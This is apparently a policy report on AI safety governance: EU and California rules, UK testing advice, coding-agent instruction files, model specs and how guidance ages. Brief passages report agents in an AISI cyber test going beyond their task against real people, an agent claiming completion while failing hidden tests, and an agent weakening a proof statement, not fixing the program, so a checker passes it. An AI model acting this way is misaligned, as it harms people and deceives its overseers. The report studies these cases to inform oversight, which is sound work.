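The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025 without a similar postponement, although their standard was also unfinished. The Act provides for a code of practice as a temporary substitute. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in less than a year, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that could pose risks on a very large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

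A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and decide in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It must examine each model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. OpenAI promised in May 2026 to rate its new models in essentially the same areas. Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It must also bring in outside evaluators in most cases, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

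Signing the code is optional, but developers must meet the Act's duties either way. Until a European standard replaces the code, signatories can use it to show that they comply. A company that does not sign has to show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

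The code resembles the companies' own frameworks, partly because its drafters drew on them. The developer still chooses how much risk to accept, so the code does not provide the numerical risk level that IEC 61508 would require. Under the code, however, an official with legal powers reads the developer's justification, including details not made public, and can demand more evidence. By contrast, METR relied on Anthropic's permission when it reviewed the company's reports.

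### California's law on keeping promises

California also builds on company frameworks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, and commissioned experts to advise him. Their 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, first outlined the approach now called "trust but verify". The legislature adopted much of it in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

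SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The LAO, the California legislature's nonpartisan analyst, says these companies must publish a safety framework each year that describes who is responsible, how the company identifies and reduces major risks, and how its methods align with recognised standards. A company can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it violates its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in this group.

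The law thus makes a company's voluntary promises binding but lets the company decide what to promise. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over its missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had published a commitment to them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 10 November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defends this design. It argues that if governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and the government gains ways to check it. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

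Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and admit that California still needs more people who can evaluate models, more complete information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Scott Singer and Tino Cuéllar also worked on the 2025 expert report, so they were defending an approach they had helped design. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

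The plan depends on someone being able to act on the evidence, and SB 53 gives little power to do so. FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that an earlier version let the attorney general write new rules, while the final law only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. ARI, an advocacy group, had objected to this a year before the Carnegie report. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposed letting federal agencies start formal standard-setting and hold every company to the best of the companies' commitments.

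Newsom has since moved towards ARI's position. In September, following alarm over rogue AI incidents, he issued an order that revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie report. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state, "not companies themselves", should set the baseline.

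| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force) | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety rules | The developer, under a legal duty of care | The developer | The state sets a minimum for all AI companies |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | None required | Independent testing in training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | Developers must have a verified plan, and the state can order a shutdown |
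| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Wider reporting |
| AI that designs its successor | No specific rule | No specific rule | The state can cap its development and use |

Outside checks are the most developed part of the plan, because Newsom had recently signed two bills on them. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. A California Assembly analysis describes a bill under which a commission would write minimum and advanced standards. An auditor would use the minimum standards to check whether a system meets existing law. Specially approved auditors would use the advanced standards to judge whether it goes well beyond the law and reflects emerging best practice.

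Under SB 53, an outside assessor could establish whether a developer had done what it promised, but would have no official standard for judging whether the promise was good enough. A state baseline would provide one, but California would have to write it first. NIST's history suggests starting with narrow requirements, such as how to isolate a test environment or prove that a shutdown works. A general requirement that models be "safe" would leave assessors with the same problem as the judge in the hospital case.

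Those two bills are already law, but the November recommendations are not. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Government advice written ahead of standards

Some governments have written down narrow practices without waiting for a committee or a legislature. An early attempt, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), set out practices for developers before the first international AI summit. A network of ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes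 the network's meeting in Seoul, where members also discussed unsolved problems in evaluating AI agents. Shared methods could make it easier for one country to rely on another's tests, though members are not obliged to use them.

Britain's AI Security Institute has since turned to how developers build models as well as how they test them. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk and that dangers now appear during development, before any release. The institute plans to work with developers on the most urgently needed practices, which could later inform formal standards. It is not trying to impose requirements, which should make it easier for companies to share what they know but also lets them ignore any advice that would slow them down.

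The AI Security Institute had recently learned how hard such practices are to follow. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. It made these changes in response to an accident rather than a document, although its staff were among the most experienced evaluators in the world.

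Other testers can learn from such accidents without having their own, if someone writes the lessons down. Australia's cyber security agency did so on 12 November in *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance is for organisations that test AI for hacking ability, especially where an agent can run code or use a network, or where testers have switched off some of the model's safeguards. It tells them to:

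- work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limit its permissions and use credentials that expire soon and are easy to revoke;
- rehearse an emergency shutdown, and make sure that operators can isolate the system;
- fix weaknesses and use what they learn from incidents in later tests.

The guidance also warns testers not to rely only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. The guidance is more useful than the category "insufficient isolation" in Microsoft's taxonomy, because an engineer can check each item before a test begins. It appeared less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. An ISO standard proposed on the day of the disclosure would probably still have been at an early stage by then. It is too soon to know whether testers follow the guidance.

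The weakness of such advice is that its writers depend on the companies' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute's access resumed after 17 days, but the episode showed how easily it could lose the evidence it bases its advice on.

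Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a way to give the advice more force without a new AI law. The institute would help set requirements for companies that test AI for the government, particularly for critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service, UKAS, would certify those that meet them. The government would then reward good practice through its contracts. The advice may also matter in court. If an agent escapes from a careless test and does damage, the victim's lawyers can cite the published list of precautions, and the tester will find it hard to argue that nobody knew what to do.

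## What changes when software and AI agents apply the written practice?

Testers can ignore written advice, but anyone who runs software that implements it follows part of it automatically. Evaluators now share their testing methods as code, and leading evaluators have adopted this shared software. Programmers also write instructions for AI agents, and AI companies train models on documents that describe good behaviour. Instruction files have mostly made little difference to how often coding agents succeed, though in one large experiment a paragraph of security requirements reduced scanner-reported flaws by a third. Agents also skip instructions or apply them where they don't belong, so a written rule is most dependable when separate software enforces it.

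### Testing methods as shared code

Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024. A researcher writes a test as a program that sets the tasks, the tools the model may use and the scoring. Another team can run the same program on a different model, and Inspect keeps a detailed log of each run. The shared programs and logs make results easier to compare than those in system cards. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

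In 2026 AISI added the Engineering Playbook, which covers the infrastructure around the tests in five layers. *Evaluate* is the testing framework. *Isolate* contains the agents, with stronger containment for riskier work. *Connect* manages and records requests to model providers. *Run* provides the researcher's machine, data and computing power, and *Scale* hosts the largest downloadable models on supercomputers. The Playbook links to the code AISI has released, so a team can install some of the isolation software instead of building it from a description.

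More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Apollo Research abandoned its own testing framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect, and METR has built its evaluation platform on it. Both organisations have changed how they work, and few written guides have evidence of that kind of change. But AISI chose these examples, and it gives no adoption figures for the Playbook.

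If a shared test has a mistake, such as faulty scoring, every team gets the same wrong result, and their agreement may look like confirmation. But one correction can then reach everyone who updates. Evaluators can't use Inspect to determine whether a test measures the right thing, so they still rely on prose such as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Isolation software would probably not have prevented AISI's own accident in 2026, because its testers had given the agents internet access on purpose.

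Open software doesn't make a developer's results checkable either. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that outsiders can't confirm that the developer tested the same system it released, or that the transcript is complete.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers write instruction files for AI coding agents. A project's file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in its main folder, and the agent loads it at the start of every session. It might include the command that runs the tests, or a rule against putting passwords in the code. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task, and the agent can load its contents when it needs them.

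Both formats have spread quickly. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such a file, and *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million skills. Security is rarely the main subject. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study that found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files.

Researchers have tested these files by giving agents the same tasks with and without them. Besides the two papers above, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, and *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills one at a time.

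| Test | What the agents received | Tasks | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Instruction files written by developers | 138 | Up 2.4 percentage points; could be chance |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Instruction files written by AI | 438 | Down 0.5 to 2 points; could be chance |
| Khatri | Instruction files written by developers | 17 | Up 2 points for Claude Code, down 2 for Codex; could be chance |
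| Li and colleagues | Skills selected by experts | 87 | From 33.9% to 50.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Skills the agent wrote for itself | 87 | Down 8 to 12 points |
| Han and colleagues | Public skills | 980 | From 76.6% to 76.9% of checks passed |

The instruction files did change behaviour. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and AI-written instruction files raised the cost of a task by more than 20%. Khatri attributes the lack of improvement to bugs and poor design choices by the agents, not to missing facts about the project. His sample was small, though, and he calculates that his test would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

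Expert-selected skills did much better, particularly in natural science, where success rose by 29 points, compared with 12 in software engineering. The science skills supplied procedures that the models had probably seen less often in training. But Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, which inflates the average gain. Short and medium-length skills raised success by about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by less than one. The long skills were used on different tasks, so length may not fully explain the difference.

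Of the 98 public skills, four had a statistically significant benefit and two a statistically significant harm. At the 5% significance level Han and colleagues used, about five such results would be expected by chance, so most of the six could be due to chance. Records of the agents' runs make two of the results more believable. The most helpful skill raised scores by 17.7 points because it led agents to use a code library that the task required and that half the runs without the skill never added. The most harmful skill lowered them by 17 points because agents copied its templates even where the task required something else.

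### Do agents apply every item every time?

AI agents can fail to use written guidance, even though they don't get tired or embarrassed as a surgical team might when completing a checklist. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude loaded all the relevant skills in only 49% of runs, even though they were already in its workspace. Adding unrelated skills reduced the figure to 31%.

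The omissions reduced the number of tasks Claude completed. It completed 55% when the researchers told it to load every skill, 51% when it chose for itself, and 44% with the unrelated skills present. When it had to search 34,000 public skills, none of them written for the task, it completed 38%, compared with 35% with no skills. *Skill Coverage* (2026) notes that an agent may also complete a task while using only part of what its skills describe. A project that counts only completed tasks would therefore miss a skipped safety step.

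### Security requirements for agents

In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested security instructions on a larger scale. He wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had Claude Code and Codex build each one twice, once with an added paragraph of requirements based on the OWASP Top 10. These included protecting passwords, checking users' input and securing login sessions. He then ran the same security scanners on all 400 applications.

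The scanners reported about 20 findings per application without the paragraph and 13.5 with it, and the reduction was similar for both agents. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Much of the overall improvement came from fixing simple settings, such as missing security headers. Nobody checked whether attackers could exploit the findings.

As a side effect, applications built with the paragraph also used about twice as many outside packages, and serious known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Agents treated the requirements as features to build. Among 38 pairs of applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it. An experienced developer would probably have seen that password requirements don't apply to an application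 without users.

The number of serious flaws per package did not rise, so the problem was how many packages the agents added and which ones they chose. All 67 applications that used certain packages that depend on long chains of other code had serious flaws, while the 12 that used only simpler equivalents had none. Naming the safer packages in the paragraph might remove most of the problem, though Andročec did not test this.

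Other results depend heavily on the model. Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, asked 16 models to write code that sets up servers. Without guidance, none met the CIS benchmarks, a widely used set of security settings. With the benchmarks in the prompt, four did, and the best complied with 95% to 100% of the settings, compared with 23% to 43% for code written by people. Konala and colleagues think the other 12 failed because they could not follow many constraints at once.

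Safety guidance can also make agents worse at their tasks. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety skill combined with an instruction file cut successful attacks on Codex from 25 of 60 cases to 18, but completed tasks fell from 20 to 15. A different set of guardrails for Claude Code did not reduce successful attacks. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents received the same 278-word rules file. One added a requirement that was not in the task, reported that it had finished, and failed most of the hidden tests. The other three agents' results barely changed.

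When a rule is exact, a permission setting can replace a written instruction. For example, a team can block an agent's access to a file of passwords instead of asking the agent not to open it. The block works whether or not the agent has read the instructions. This is the principle behind safe coding.

### When the instructions are wrong

An agent may apply an error in an instruction file to every project that includes the file, whereas an error in a manual harms only the readers who act on it. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested this in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, using files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering. They gave 36 programming tasks to three combinations of agent and model, with and without these files.

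The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Each agent did each task only once per condition, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The result is only partly reassuring, because an agent that does not reliably follow harmful advice may not reliably follow protective advice either.

Existing code may influence agents more than written guidance does. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents reproduce the security or insecurity of nearby code, and more so when told to follow the project's conventions. A harmless-sounding instruction such as "match the existing style" could therefore spread an old flaw.

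People can catch such errors only if they know what influenced the agent. Claude Code named the harmful file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out extra checks because of instructions in the file and warned that a malformed input could cause a fault. The other agent, OpenCode, mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never open. In every condition, 80% to 92% of the programs still passed the ordinary tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have accepted insecure code without learning why a check was missing.

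### Patterns written by language models

Agents can write the guidance as well as read it. *Patterns for a New Generation* (Corneli, Danoff and colleagues, 2026) shows language models producing design patterns from a template. Each pattern has a summary, a context, a tension between two considerations, a suggested action, the reason for it, next steps for testing the pattern and, optionally, evidence. A coding agent selects a pattern as it works, records why it chose it, and later records what happened.

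The system gives each pattern a starting confidence score, adapting Alexander's asterisks. A pattern with evidence and no remaining next steps scores 0.9, while one with neither evidence nor next steps scores 0.2. The software calculates the score by checking which fields contain text, so a pattern would still get the higher score if a model had invented the evidence. Similarly, GPT-4o got full marks from the NeurIPS checklist assistant for invented details.

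Corneli and colleagues acknowledge that following the template doesn't make a pattern good, and they define a pattern as something that has survived repeated use and review. Their system is a proof of concept that does not yet check an agent's records against the code or its tests. Results from *SkillsBench* are a reason for caution, since agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and others followed confidently worded but mistaken advice.

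### Rules or reasons in model specs

A model spec is a developer's written description of how its models should behave. Signatories of the EU's code of practice must give regulators such a description. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, it must cover the model's principles, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

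Developers also use these documents in training. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) explains that OpenAI taught its o-series models to read and reason about its Model Spec before answering, and used challenge prompts to measure whether the models followed it. The Spec's principles at that time were broad objectives, hard rules, and defaults that users or developers could change.

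On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style but kept firm safety limits and a chain of command for conflicting instructions, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the changes because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation.

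A detailed rule is easier to test than a principle. Evaluators can check whether a model ever reveals a password, but they may disagree about whether it showed "care". If a rule comes without a reason, though, a model can't tell when the rule doesn't apply, which may be why Andročec's agents added logins to applications without users. Principles are vague, so they need good examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Spec similar in substance to the old one and objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

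Some matters still call for a firm rule. A developer might require a model to always accept being shut down, because people may need to stop it precisely when its judgement is wrong. Firm rules work less well for questions about medicines, because a safe answer depends on who is asking and why.

The new Spec is partly an aim for future models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect it, and the company is exploring new training methods. General advice on writing specs is just as new. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) published *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* through the Safe AI Forum in November because they had found little guidance that was independent of the developers. It includes a taxonomy of specs and eight open problems.

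### Requirements that a computer can prove

The strictest written requirement is a mathematical statement about a program, with a proof that a computer checks. The proof covers every input that meets the stated conditions, whereas a test tries only some. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Such proofs have usually taken too much work for ordinary software. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct took 20 person-years. An AI agent that writes the proofs could reduce that work. Attempting a proof can also expose bugs, because nobody can prove that a program has a property it lacks.

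Unlike an agent with a skill file, a proof checker can't skip a line, but it checks only the statement it receives. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs. A payment program with a proof of memory safety could still send money to the wrong account.

People therefore still have to understand what each statement means and why its conditions are there. An agent told to make a failing proof pass could weaken the statement instead of fixing the program, and the checker would accept the result.

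## How fast does written safety guidance go out of date, and what keeps it current?

Most AI safety guidance goes out of date because it describes models, attacks and tests that other people keep changing. A proof about a program lasts longer, since it stays valid until someone changes the program. Nobody seems to have measured how long AI safety guidance lasts, but medical researchers have measured theirs. Half of a group of good medical reviews needed an update within about five and a half years, while half of one body's advice on COVID-19 drugs lasted less than a year. If AI guidance ages as fast as the drug advice, a standard that takes three years to write will be mostly out of date when it is published. A company can update its own policy much faster, but a policy does little to constrain a company that can change it at any time.

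### How long medical evidence lasts

A systematic review combines the results of existing trials on a medical question. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) took 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for newer trials that would have changed them. It counted a review as due for an update if the new trials made a main result gain or lose statistical significance, changed its size by at least half, or revealed a harm or caveat that would affect treatment.

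The median time to a signal that a review needed an update was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). But 23% of the reviews had a signal within two years, and 7% had one on the day they came out. Reviews on heart disease and related conditions reached that point at 2.7 times the rate of the others. A review that needs an update isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers also judged the need for updates without consulting specialists in each subject.

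Some reviews were already out of date when they appeared because publication was slow. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found that the median gap between the last search for trials and publication was eight months, and the longest was almost four years.

### Living guidelines

Some medical organisations now publish "living" guidelines. They search for new evidence continually and update single recommendations without waiting to revise the whole document. According to *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*, they agree in advance on what will trigger an update. Teams working on COVID-19 guidelines searched daily at the height of the pandemic, while those working on stroke guidelines search every three months.

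McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, tracked 1,182 recommendations from 26 living guidelines kept by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The median recommendation lasted 739 days, or about two years, compared with five years for NICE's earlier guidelines. Advice on drugs lasted 335 days and advice on other treatments 775. Once NICE had decided on an update, it took 29 days on average to publish it. These lifespans include small edits, so some recommendations counted as expired only because NICE had corrected a link.

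Recommendations based on numerical evidence lasted 321 days, while those based only on the committee's consensus lasted 739. Much of the consensus advice concerned how to organise services, but a similar gap appeared among recommendations about treatments alone. The consensus advice may have lasted longer because it was sounder, but it also cited no studies, so new research had less to contradict. Vague AI safety principles may also last because they give new research little to contradict.

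New evidence often leaves a guideline's recommendations unchanged. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, looked at 44 topics in Australia's stroke guidelines. New studies had been added for 40 of them since 2017, but the recommendations had changed for only eight and were being revised for another six. When the guideline's experts were asked how often to search for evidence on a topic, they chose "yearly" more often than any other interval, and "monthly" in only three of 57 answers.

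*Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?* (Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 69% of users said they trusted the living stroke guidelines, which are constantly updated, more than the older fixed versions. Only about 1% of the mailing list responded, so the respondents were probably the keener users. Just over half of the developers said the new method had increased their workload. The World Health Organization has issued more than 400 recommendations on maternal and newborn health and updates the most important ones first, as *Developing and applying a 'living guidelines' approach to WHO recommendations* explains.

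### A simple model of ageing

The effect of slow drafting is easier to see in a model. This one is an illustration, and its figures for AI are assumptions. Suppose the items in a document expire at a constant rate r, so that a share e^(−rt) is still valid after t years. The writers settle the content, spend L years getting it approved, and replace every expired item at each revision, T years apart. The average share of valid items between revisions is then

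V = e^(−rL) × (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

The first factor is the share of items still current when drafting ends. The second is the average share of those items that stay current between one edition and the next. If half the items expire within M years, the expiry rate is r = ln 2 / M.

| Median life of an item | Drafting time | Time between revisions | Valid at publication | Valid on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
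| 5.5 years | 3 years | 5 years | 69% | 51% |
| 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 13% | 3% |
| 1 year | 3 years | 6 months | 13% | 11% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 6 months | 84% | 71% |
| 1 year | None | 6 months | 100% | 85% |

If guidance has a median life of one year, the share that is still valid halves each year, and only an eighth is left after three years of drafting. Revising more often then helps very little, even if several teams work on overlapping drafts. A standards body in this position would have to speed up its drafting first.

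A constant rate fits the medical reviews fairly well. With a median of 5.5 years, the model predicts that 12% would need an update within a year and 22% within two; the actual figures were 15% and 23%. A constant rate probably fits AI guidance less well, because the pace of AI progress changes. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If guidance expires faster when models improve faster, a revision interval that worked last year may now be too long.

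Some of the model's other assumptions overstate the problem, and others understate it. A committee can correct its draft until the final vote, so the true delay is often shorter than the full drafting time. But revisers miss some expired items, and readers go on using old editions. One new kind of AI model can also make a whole chapter obsolete at once, so a single document may age far better or worse than average. The model also assumes that expired items are merely useless, when they can do harm. Organisations had to follow the American tax authority's rule that staff must keep changing their passwords even after experts had turned against it.

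### Drafting times and revision intervals

| Document | Time to draft | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standards | About three years | Review at least every five years, which may leave the text unchanged |
| OWASP Top 10 for web applications | Varies; test data may lag a new weakness by years | 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025 |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Varies; depends on reports of real intrusions | Usually twice a year |
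| MITRE ATLAS | Varies; also draws on research | At least three updates from September 2025 to May 2026 |
| Anthropic's safety framework | Not published | First version in September 2023; version 3.0 in February 2026 and 3.4 in July |
| OpenAI's safety framework | Not published | First version in December 2023; version 2 in April 2025 |
| *Design Patterns* (Gamma and co-authors) | Not published | No second edition since 1994 |
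| CSIRO's *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* | Literature search ended in July 2022; paper dated 2023 | Some additions after a trial on a chatbot |
| Huang and Zhou's agent patterns | Not published | Revised between March and May 2026 |

The three-year and five-year figures in the model are close to ISO's normal timetable. Formal standards can be revised faster than that. ASME publishes a new edition of its boiler code every two years, and permanent committees handle proposed changes in between.

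Pattern catalogues are the least reliably maintained. The 1994 book *Design Patterns* remains useful because programmers still face the problems it describes. An AI catalogue published as a research paper may have no maintainer a year later, and researchers usually get more credit for a new catalogue than for updating an old one. That may help explain why several overlapping catalogues of agent patterns appeared in 2026.

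Frequent updates don't guarantee that a document is current. ATLAS has grown quickly, but adding an attack is easier than deciding that an old one no longer works.

### What lasts and what doesn't

The principle of least privilege has lasted since 1975, although engineers now apply it to tasks as well as job roles. The structure of a safety argument also lasts. For example, the cyber template's list of possible attackers is still useful after a model has passed the tests. Reporting duties tend to last too. A rule that companies must report a serious incident within 15 days doesn't depend on what the latest model can do.

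Guidance tied to test scores goes out of date quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months. If a framework defines danger as a score on a particular test, that threshold can therefore stop being useful before the framework's next scheduled review. Guidance that lists specific attacks has a similar problem, because an attacker can reword a prompt injection as soon as a filter recognises the old wording.

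The advice that goes out of date fastest is often the most useful. "Choose safe components" will still be true in ten years, but a list of packages without serious known flaws helps a programmer or coding agent more, and that list could be wrong next month. Writers can include both if they keep them separate, as NICE could update its advice on a drug without changing its advice on how to run a clinic.

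### The ageing of compute thresholds

Europe's and California's laws use training compute to decide which models need close attention, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. Compute is an attractive measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Until recently, the main worry was that such thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), linked California's yearly review of its definitions to this risk of "scope creep".

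The opposite problem appeared in December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of them set new performance records, Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. So some of the world's most capable models fell below California's threshold.

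Better algorithms are the main reason. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of g each year, the requirement after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ.

Ho and colleagues estimated g at about six. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and would fall below the European line in about 15 months. With g = 3, that would take just over two years. A fixed line can therefore catch hundreds of ordinary models that use a lot of compute and miss a dangerous one that uses little.

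The California law may well still cover Anthropic, because Kaplan was describing only most of the year's models. The largest may be above the line, and training just one such model makes a company a "frontier developer". But the duty to publish a transparency report, as the National Law Review describes it, applies to each new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model below the line doesn't need one. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company could cite the definition and publish nothing. A company that trained only models efficient enough to stay below the line would escape the law altogether, whatever its revenue.

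California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change these definitions. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's post, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law, as published in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well, but outsiders struggle to verify it. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude have typically been too high.

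*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advised regulators to use compute as a first filter, update the threshold and add other measures. This still seems sensible, as long as models below the threshold can also be selected for testing. Loss would not be a safe replacement for compute. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index.

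### What fast revision costs

All this favours documents that can change quickly. But a promise is useful mainly when its maker would prefer to break it, and a company that can rewrite its safety policy at that moment is not bound by it. Eight days before Anthropic released a model, it narrowed the kinds of thieves that the security required for that model had to stop. The change may have been reasonable, but outsiders could not rely on the earlier wording when it was about to apply.

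The company that must follow a frontier safety framework also edits it, so it can loosen its own rules. Living guidelines in medicine largely avoid this problem because a panel revises them, and individual surgeons can't. Recommendations published by the Governor of California in November would have the state set baseline standards, which a company couldn't loosen alone. The state would then have to keep those standards current.

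Legislators can also loosen a rule just before it takes effect, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems. But they have to do it publicly, and people who would lose protection can object before the vote.

### Revising without giving up the promise

One remedy is to state the duty in the main text and put the details likely to go out of date in an annex that is easier to change. For agent permissions, the duty might be that every agent has only the access its task requires. The annex would list approved isolation software, the maximum life of a credential and the current attack tests. Someone other than the company bound by the duty should control the annex, because the company could otherwise make the duty meaningless by changing the details.

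Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the compute threshold without a new law. California's lawmakers dropped a similar power from their bill to satisfy its opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), so changing the threshold there requires an act of the legislature. This gives companies a definition they can plan around, but a wrong definition could stay in force longer. Other states could face the same delay. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

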